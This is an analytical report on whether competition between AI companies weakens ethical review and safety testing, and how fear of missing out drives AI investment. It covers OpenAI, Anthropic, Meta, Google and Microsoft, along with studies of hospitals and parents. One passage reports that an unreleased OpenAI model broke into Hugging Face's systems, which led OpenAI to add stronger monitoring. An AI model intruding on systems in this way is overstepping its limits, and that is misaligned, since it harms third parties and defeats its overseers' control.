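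Some reviewers had no protection if they spoke up. Dave left a company after realising he might have to tell a team to cancel a launch at the last minute, a decision he was not senior enough to make. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or other worries, so the interviews may leave out some of the people who felt most at risk.

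Ali and colleagues also point out that a company can follow its review policy and still achieve little. For example, every team might fill in a fairness checklist without anyone changing a model because of the answers. They cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said that clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. The number of completed reviews is therefore a poor measure of whether review works.

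### Reviewers without authority

Frimpong has a name for review that exists but changes little. "Ethics suppression" occurs when a company formally has ethical oversight, but that oversight has little practical influence on decisions. Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned earlier, describes five ways this can happen:

- Reviewers can advise but cannot challenge or delay a launch.
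- Faster development leaves them less time.
- Managers give priority to speed and technical progress.
- Several departments share responsibility, so nobody clearly has it.
- The company displays its ethical commitments in public but gives the people behind them little power.

Ethics suppression is about authority, unlike ethics washing, which is about reputation. A company engages in ethics suppression if it sincerely wants its review board's opinion but gives the board two days to study a complicated model. To solve this problem, the company would have to give the board more time or the power to postpone the launch, since caring more about ethics would not solve it.

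Suppression is similar to decoupling, the lasting gap between policy and practice, but Frimpong expects suppression to rise and fall with competition. Researchers could test this by checking whether reviewers lose influence after a rival's launch and regain it when the pressure eases. Frimpong did not follow the companies over time in this way.

The evidence that competition is the cause is weak. Frimpong's account of Google relies heavily on the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in late 2020 and early 2021, and cites a 2019 source for cuts to ethics teams. All of this happened before ChatGPT intensified the competition. Frimpong found less visible conflict over review at Microsoft but still counted the company as an example because it faced the same commercial pressures. The presence of those pressures doesn't show that they weakened Microsoft's ethical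 review.

Because Frimpong chose companies with known disputes, the study cannot show how often competition leaves review intact, and nobody checked whether a second person would have classified the documents the same way. Internal records might show that reviewers won arguments that never became public, or that they lost many more. The study is most useful as a list of questions for a company: whether its reviewers can veto a launch, whom they report to, and whether they have ever used their power when a delay was expensive.

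### Recorded decisions

Decisions can show more than general complaints, especially when a company explains them. The table covers nine from 2023 to 2026.

| Decision | Did the company publicly cite rivals? | Review or safeguards that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Google releases the chatbot Bard, March 2023 | No | A limited launch with warnings |
| Microsoft lays off an ethics team, March 2023 | No | A central responsible-AI office and staff in product teams |
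| OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards, April 2025 | Yes | Safeguards stricter than the rival's |
| OpenAI reportedly shortens safety tests, April 2025 | No | Automated tests and some expert investigations |
| Meta plans to automate risk reviews, May 2025 | No | Human review of new or complicated cases |
| OpenAI delays an open model, July 2025 | No | Extra safety tests |
| Anthropic drops a promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes | Published risk reports and safety plans |
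| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Access for selected organisations only |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026 | No | Checks during research, internal use and release |

### Google and Microsoft in 2023

ChatGPT's success pressured Google and Microsoft to release their own chatbots. In April 2023 the *New York Times* reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the release of Bard because they believed it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, edited their report before it went to senior managers. She told the newspaper that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks to the report. Google then released Bard as a limited experiment. The reviewers could not block the launch, but the internal discussion may have made it more cautious.

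The same article quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later". Schillace argued for postponing such problems on the grounds that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first". The email is one of the most direct links between race language and review, but it comes from one executive and does not show which checks, if any, Microsoft skipped as a result.

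Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in March 2023. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports the company's defence that it was moving ethics work from a central team into the groups that build products. The move could bring reviewers in earlier, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted. It could also leave them reporting to the managers whose launches they might delay.

The newsletter *Platformer*, which broke the story of the layoffs, reported that a Microsoft vice president had earlier told the team that top executives were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft was also cutting 10,000 jobs at the time, so the layoffs might have happened without any race. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules.

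### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), takes its competitors into account. The policy covers severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, "Critical", it needs them even during development.

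The framework includes an exception that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

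There is a reasonable argument for relaxing a safeguard when a rival lacks it. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, refusing the same request in ChatGPT may prevent few attacks, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. The refusals would still inconvenience honest users, such as security researchers.

But a second unsafe model may add to the danger. Many people use only one chatbot, and some would not look for another. The rival might also withdraw or fix its model a month later, after OpenAI had already relaxed its rules.

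The clause could also spread one company's low standards through the industry. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the first two have clauses like OpenAI's, both could lower their safeguards to 4 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each company would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

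At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses makes the final judgement. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". In Frimpong's terms, the group is an advisory review body with no veto.

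Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. The clause does at least require OpenAI to tell the public when it lowers its standards because of a rival. A company without such a rule might lower them quietly. OpenAI also used race language to limit the exception, saying it would keep its safeguards ahead of the other developer's to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

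### Shorter tests

A few days before OpenAI published the new framework, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described a drop from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change reckless and argued that more powerful models needed more caution. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the *Financial Times* had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and that testers had fewer resources.

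These articles all repeat one newspaper's investigation, so they do not independently confirm it. Eight informants are still fairly strong evidence that tests became shorter. The reason is harder to establish. The articles connect the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, but OpenAI did not cite rivals when it described its new approach to testing.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers another explanation. The company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training, so it had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still investigate more deeply to check that these tests measured the right things.

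More frequent releases complicate the comparison with GPT-4. If a company replaces one launch a year, tested for 26 weeks, with ten smaller ones tested for a week each, testing time per launch falls by 96 per cent, but total testing time falls by 62 per cent. Smaller updates may also need less testing. But automated tests can only check for dangers that someone has already thought of, and people need time to find new ones. The faster schedule may itself be a response to competition, in which case the two explanations partly overlap.

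### Tighter rules at the same company

OpenAI's later conduct does not show a simple decline. By August 2026 it had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by rewriting the framework, introducing safeguards earlier in development, strengthening monitoring, and pausing some training.

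*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that cared only about speed would have preferred to use that computing power to build better models.

Thinking about rivals can lead AI companies to take more precautions as well as fewer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, mentioned other developers as a reason to hurry with safety work, because he wanted to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

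The break-in at another company may have mattered more than any change in competition, because it made the harm from weak safeguards easy to see. OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the break-in and said the measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* found that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed. Reorganisations are difficult to judge from outside because the same people may do the same work under a new manager, or keep their titles but lose influence.

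In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. This requirement would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

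### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined most new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy breaches or harm to children. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

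Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complicated issues. According to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

NPR linked Meta's plan to automate reviews to a long-running effort to move faster amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others. Meta did not mention rivals in its explanation. Automation also saves money, and a large company makes so many small changes that having experts review each one in detail may waste their time.

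If a product team overlooks a danger when it fills in the form, Meta's software may treat a risky feature as routine and approve it without human review. The people who fill in the form also want to launch the feature, and Smith and colleagues' interviews suggest that their promotions may depend on launching it. Meta could test the system by having human reviewers check a random sample of automated approvals and counting how often they would have decided differently.

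### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that weakened a commitment and named competition as the reason. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. A new version in February 2026 no longer committed the company to do this regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

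Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The argument concerns real competition and could be right even if nobody used the word "race". It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, because it lets the company keep building products. Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn.

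The company had other reasons besides competition. It had found it harder than expected to measure whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped would bind everyone. The company kept other parts of its review, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety.

The new policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If its executives think a rival is level with them, the policy does not commit them to wait, however dangerous the model is. An exaggerated report of a rival's progress could therefore be enough to remove the commitment. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer safety precautions when they think their lead is smaller.

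### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

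OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it did not mention rivals. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Even if the researchers broke a rule, the rule may hinder useful outside review. Researchers can also have sincere safety concerns and still mishandle confidential information.

Competition may have contributed to weaker review without anyone intending it. A company with close rivals has good reason to keep the details of unreleased models secret, but outside evaluators need some of those details to do their work. As the secrets become more valuable, staff find it harder to know what they may share.

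The dismissals could also affect people who weren't involved. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Dave, in Ali and colleagues' study, left a job because nobody would have protected him if he raised a problem. Other employees may conclude from a public dismissal that they wouldn't be protected either, whatever the real reason for the dismissal.

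OpenAI still had formal checks. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. Such checks rely partly on people willing to report what they find.

### Products that companies held back

In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release a model with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Sam Altman postponed the release, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were public. On the same day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong model that was free to download. OpenAI waited until August 5 to release its model.

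In the tests, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. They concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. The delay lasted less than a month, and OpenAI may have used some of the time to improve the product. Still, the company accepted a public delay when a rival had just launched.

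Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did this two months after dropping its promise to pause training, which suggests that a change in a company's written policy may reveal little about its next decision.

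A restricted release can also help a company commercially by attracting attention, limiting demand for scarce computing power and building relationships with large customers. Anthropic could still earn money from the model and continue to develop it, so it gave up less than it would have by pausing training. Companies may find it easiest to hold back a product when they can keep working on the next one.

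## How does fear of missing out shape investment in AI and its adoption?

Organizations act on fear of missing out when they invest in or adopt a technology mainly because others are doing so and being left behind seems worse than a bad investment. Some chief executives of companies that build AI say they would rather spend too much than too little. The fear is harder to measure among the hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses that buy AI, because they may also want it for its benefits. In both groups, the fear can weaken ethical review by leading organizations to commit money before anyone has asked whether the project is a good idea.

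### Builders who would rather overspend

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Asia Business Daily's *Overinvestment Is Better* reported soon afterwards that other technology companies were following the same policy. Pichai reasoned that Alphabet would have plenty of uses for its data centres even if it built too many, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* that he was still defending the spending in February 2026.

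Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument in September 2025, after Meta had committed at least $600 billion to its American data centres and operations through 2028. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried that superintelligence might be possible within three years and that Meta might have built too slowly to take advantage of it. He also acknowledged that many companies that built railways and fibre-optic networks had borrowed too much and gone out of business.

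Spending has continued to grow. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital investments between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year also rose:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
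| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Investors do not always reward heavy spending on AI. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day when its results disappointed investors, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

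### When overspending is the safer mistake

Preferring to overspend can be perfectly rational. Suppose that extra spending has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V* after costs, and that the company would lose an amount *L* for good if it failed. On average, the spending pays when

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L*,

which means that *p* must be greater than *L* / (*V* + *L*). If a company could lose $200 billion or gain $1 trillion, a 17 per cent chance of success is enough. If it could recover half of the $200 billion by using the data centres for something else, it needs only a 9 per cent chance.

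Competition makes the bet worse. If four companies spend the same amount and only one can win, each has a one-in-four chance of winning the prize, if it exists. For a company to break even on average, the prize would have to be 67 per cent likely to exist, or 36 per cent if half of the money were recoverable. Recovering the money would be harder if all four overbuilt, because they would all have spare computing power at the same time.

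The argument works best for a company that can survive the loss. In February 2026, Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic could not follow it (Fortune, 2026). Data centres take one or two years to build and reserve, so Anthropic has to guess its future revenue. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power for 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

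Amodei still felt pressure to spend. In December 2025 he said that competition between companies and the need to compete with "our authoritarian adversaries" created "a lot of pressure to push things". By his account, both kinds of competition encourage a company to take more financial risk.

### Copying a rival and fearing one

A company might invest in AI because its rivals do and it thinks they know something it doesn't. This becomes herding when each company takes the others' spending as evidence that the investment is worthwhile, even though the others may also be relying on what their rivals spend.

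Suppose five companies each study whether a new type of data centre will be profitable, and each study has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If the odds are even beforehand and all five independent studies are favourable, the chance that the data centre will be profitable is about 99 per cent. But if only one company does a study and the other four copy its decision to invest, the chance is only 70 per cent. Someone who sees only that five companies have invested cannot tell which of these happened.

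A company might follow a rival into AI because it assumes the rival is right. It might also follow a rival it believes is wrong, because it fears losing customers before the mistake becomes clear. Better evidence about whether AI is profitable could prevent the first kind of copying, but might not prevent the second.

The builders' spending is not proof of herding. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 per cent, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. This demand is good evidence that much of the new capacity is useful now, but it cannot show that data centres planned for 2028 will be. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that one sign of a bubble would be people talking only about technology companies and not about benefits elsewhere, such as new drugs.

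Sam Altman said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's building plans but not OpenAI's. Every builder could sincerely think the same about its own plans, and together they could still build too much.

### Two experiments with European companies

In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tested how companies react to learning what their competitors are doing. They studied 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries through a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In late 2025, they told a random half of the firms how many businesses of similar size in the same industry had invested in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. These firms then planned to devote 10.1 per cent of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3 per cent among firms that received no information.

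Firms responded mainly to what they believed about competitors in their own country. For each percentage point a firm added to its estimate of the share of domestic competitors that would invest in AI, it raised AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect. Talk of a race between countries may therefore influence an ordinary company less than news about a domestic rival, although the experiment did not include Chinese or American competitors.

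Before the experiment, firms underestimated domestic competitors' investment by an average of 14 percentage points. Most of these managers thought fewer rivals used AI than really did, and correcting the mistake made them want to invest more. This does not fit the idea that managers rush into AI because hype makes them think everyone else already has it.

Baumann and colleagues found a stronger reaction in countries' less concentrated markets, where rivals are a greater threat. This suggests fear of falling behind played a part, since a monopolist could learn from other firms but would have no rival to fear.

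An earlier experiment gave less support to this explanation. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. The information raised firms' intention to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on their plans for AI, though the results do not rule out a modest one. The reaction was, if anything, larger in more concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were also learning from each other. Both experiments measured companies' plans, which managers may not carry out.

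### What executives say

Surveys about missing out are harder to interpret. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 65 per cent of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared that their business was "missing out on opportunities because of lack of investment". The figure was 53 per cent a year earlier, according to CXO Insight ME's *New Cisco Research*.

Cisco sells the networking equipment that companies need for AI, so it benefits if executives think they are spending too little. Its question also didn't mention competitors. Since 60 per cent of the executives said AI had exceeded their expectations in 2025, some may have wanted to spend more simply because AI was working.

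The Conference Board, a business research group with less of a stake in the answer, found that the share of chief executives planning to increase capital spending rose from 22 to 35 per cent in one quarter, according to CIO Dive. But this covers capital spending of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI, let alone to fear of missing out.

A survey of health executives by the consultancy Sage Growth Partners found little sign of a rush into AI. Only 10 per cent said their organisations were pursuing it aggressively, according to the American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?* Two-thirds were investing in AI for patient care, although only 12 per cent thought current algorithms were robust enough to rely on. They may have invested because they feared missing out, or they may have been sensibly trying the technology on a small scale before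 trusting it.

Organisations that face little commercial competition can still feel pressure to imitate others so that they don't look old-fashioned. Researchers call this "mimetic pressure". *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability* (2025) describes organisations that copy early adopters of AI to keep their legitimacy and avoid being seen as laggards. A public body with no customers to lose, for example, might buy a chatbot for this reason.

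Interviews in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) show how pressure to keep up with competitors reaches staff. One interviewee described being asked what the organisation was doing about AI because "we've seen competitor X doing this". Others mentioned the stress of having no prototype when competitors had already announced theirs. The interviews do not establish how common this pressure is.

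### Parents who would ban AI but still pay for it

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, a University of Chicago working paper, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to separate the pressure to keep up from concern about long-term harm. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model. Parents answered separately for four situations, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The larger the share, the more a child without AI might fall behind.

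The researchers encouraged honest answers by entering parents into a draw in which one in 100 would receive either the subscription or a random sum of money. A selected parent got the subscription if they had valued it at more than that sum, so misstating its value could only leave them worse off.

The researchers also varied what they told parents about the risks. All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. A random half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

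| What changed | Effect on what parents would pay | Effect on support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Other teenagers' AI use rose from 20% to 80% | Up by about $11, or more than 60% | No clear effect in a separate experiment |
| Parents read about the long-term risk | Down by $0.36, not statistically significant | Up from 44% to 57% |

On average, parents who read the warning came to believe that AI would harm students' reasoning, while the other parents still expected a benefit. Yet those who read it would pay almost as much for the subscription as those who didn't. They also had a stronger preference for a world in which *no* student could use AI.

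Bursztyn and colleagues describe a rat race in which a parent may think that all children would be better off without AI but still buy it because the other children have it. They asked 458 parents who preferred a ban why they let their child use AI. About 20 per cent mentioned pressure to keep up, which was the most common reason. Others said, for example, that they allowed AI only outside schoolwork or that the school required it.

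Parents might instead have thought that AI must be good if so many teenagers used it. Another experiment tested this by telling parents that either 40 or 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure did not significantly change how highly parents rated the product or how many wanted a ban. This makes it less likely that parents were judging AI's quality by its popularity. However, the figures moved parents' estimates of teenagers' AI use by only 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

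The $11 increase may overstate the effect of peer use in real life, because each parent saw all four situations together, which made the differences easy to notice. Only half of the people who tried the question about how the draw worked got it right and could continue, so the results may not represent parents in general. In a second experiment that left out the short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still fairly small.

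### From parents to organisations

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies may behave the same way. If rivals invest in data centres, a company may follow for fear of falling behind, even if it expects to lose money on the investment itself. The researchers did not test this.

The resemblance is closest when organisations compete for a fixed reward, such as market share, and the harm comes later or falls on someone else. In those cases, telling managers about the risks might do little to change what they buy, but they might still support a rule that applied to everyone, just as many parents supported a ban.

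Organisations also differ from parents in ways that could make them more careful. A bank can employ people to test a product, try it in one branch and sue the supplier if it fails. Patients often choose a hospital because it is nearby, so a hospital that adopts AI a year late may lose few of them. But a manager may leave before any long-term harm appears, while a parent cares about the child who would suffer it.

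### Did hospitals skip the checks?

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether early adopters neglect safeguards. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed survey answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024. The questions covered generative AI built into patient records and predictive AI, an older technology that estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate.

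The researchers counted how many of three checks each hospital ran, using its own patients' data, on most or all of its predictive AI. The checks were tests for accuracy, tests for bias, and monitoring after introduction.

| Checks on predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
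| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that ran no checks were the slowest to adopt generative AI, probably because checking and adopting both take money and expertise. But hospitals that ran all three checks were less likely to be using it already than those that ran one or two, and much more likely to be planning to adopt it in the next year. This fits the idea that careful hospitals wait a little longer.

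The table also implies that about 23 per cent of the hospitals using both kinds of AI ran none of these checks on most of their predictive models, while 47 per cent ran all three. A minority of early adopters therefore moved ahead without basic safeguards.

One decision by a large hospital chain can cover many hospitals, which complicates these figures. Among for-profit hospitals, 51 per cent planned to adopt generative AI within a year and fewer than 7 per cent already used it. The survey also did not cover whether hospitals had tested the generative AI itself, consulted their staff, or felt pressure from competitors.

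Testing of predictive AI became more common among hospitals as its use spread. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office, found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share that tested most or all of their models rose from 44 to 57 per cent for bias and from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy. Describing the same data, the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* warned chief executives that "competitive pressure is rising". Testing can evidently increase even when hospitals hear warnings of this kind.

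### Whether copying pays

Few organisations would say they started an AI project out of fear, so it is hard to tell how such projects turned out. Untangled's *The Copycat Economy*, a blog post, attributes poor results to imitation and cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab study in which 95 per cent of organisations saw no return on their AI investments. AI has improved a great deal since then, and a project can also fail to make money because it is new or badly managed.

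Some research suggests that investors reward companies for following their peers into AI. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used employees' profiles to measure how closely companies copied their peers in hiring people with AI skills. Copying was associated with about $630,000 more in capital investment, but only for companies able to absorb what they learned from others.

In the dissertation *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, Ju (2026) found that companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital than those that reported it accurately, but didn't perform better. Shares in the companies that overstated also appeared overvalued for a time. A manager who sees a rival raise money after announcing an AI project therefore can't conclude that the project works.

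### Review after the money is spent

Ethical review is most useful before an organisation commits, when it can still change what the organisation builds or buys. Fear of missing out leads organisations to commit first and review afterwards. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips will be useful for five years. Each week the chips sit idle wastes about $38 million of that investment, so a six-week review of the model meant to run on them could waste about $230 million, plus any lost sales.

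The pressure on reviewers is weaker while demand for chips exceeds supply, because the company can rent out its chips during the review. If demand fell, the chips would be harder to rent out and the company would need revenue more urgently. Reviewers could therefore face the most pressure after a spending boom ends.

Alphabet's accounts listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending beyond 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Nobody can yet review the AI models that will exist in 2031, but a company that has already paid for the computing power to run them will have a strong reason to release them.

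Shareholders also have a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported that investors began to consider what a slowdown might cost them after industry leaders called for one in September 2026. Optimism about AI had been the main cause of stock market gains over the previous year, so even a well-justified pause could reduce the value of many people's savings.

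Public scrutiny can also come too late. Platformer, citing the *New York Times*, describes how Meta arranged to build a huge data centre in Louisiana through dozens of non-disclosure agreements, on a rushed timeline and with up to $10 billion in tax breaks. State officials announced the deal without holding a public meeting first. Residents could still object afterwards, but by then the company and the state had a stake in going ahead.

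Buyers of AI can often back out at lower cost than builders can. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 American hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for software that takes notes during medical appointments when the supplier failed to meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a 25-member committee, which included clinical and ethics staff, decided to drop the supplier. The committee had the authority to refuse, and the renegotiation gave it a convenient time to do so. Reviewers get that opportunity every year if the hospital signs one-year contracts, but a hospital that signs for ten years may have to pay a large penalty to act on what they find.

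## Does time spent on ethical review lose the race?

A few weeks of ethical review would probably not erase the United States' lead over China, because by most measures the best Chinese models are at least four months behind. But the same delay could easily let one American company overtake another. People who say that review loses the race assume that a lead lasts long enough to be worth protecting and that review takes long enough to erase it.

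### Is China in the same race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the US-China race for dominance in AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his core argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone who promotes the strong version of this one is in the West, and many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. The companies that are racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

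Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, give evidence for this in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its leaders were more interested in using AI to make the economy less dependent on cheap exports. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chinese companies also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

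The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support. *Against racing to AGI* also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2025 paper, still thought China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

China does compete in AI. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says cautiously that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

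Chinese companies also make good products. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40 per cent less, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Good companies do not prove that the Chinese state wants AGI, but they would help it move quickly if it later decided to pursue it.

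Some analysts think the United States and China are in a contest in which being first is decisive. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles but questions it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race to intensify as AGI gets closer. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

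Part of this disagreement is about timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI eventually. Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about what China is doing now, and Aschenbrenner about what it will do later. In that case, time spent on review puts the United States at less of a disadvantage now than it would after China had joined the race.

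A lead could also be valuable without being decisive. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* describes the argument that countries unable to agree to slow down should race even for a gradual economic and military advantage. Its author calls this reasoning sloppy and thinks such a race would be deeply regrettable. If the advantage is gradual, a six-week delay loses roughly six weeks' worth of it, and officials can weigh that loss against the harm a review might prevent.

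### How far behind are Chinese models?

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly, citing figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

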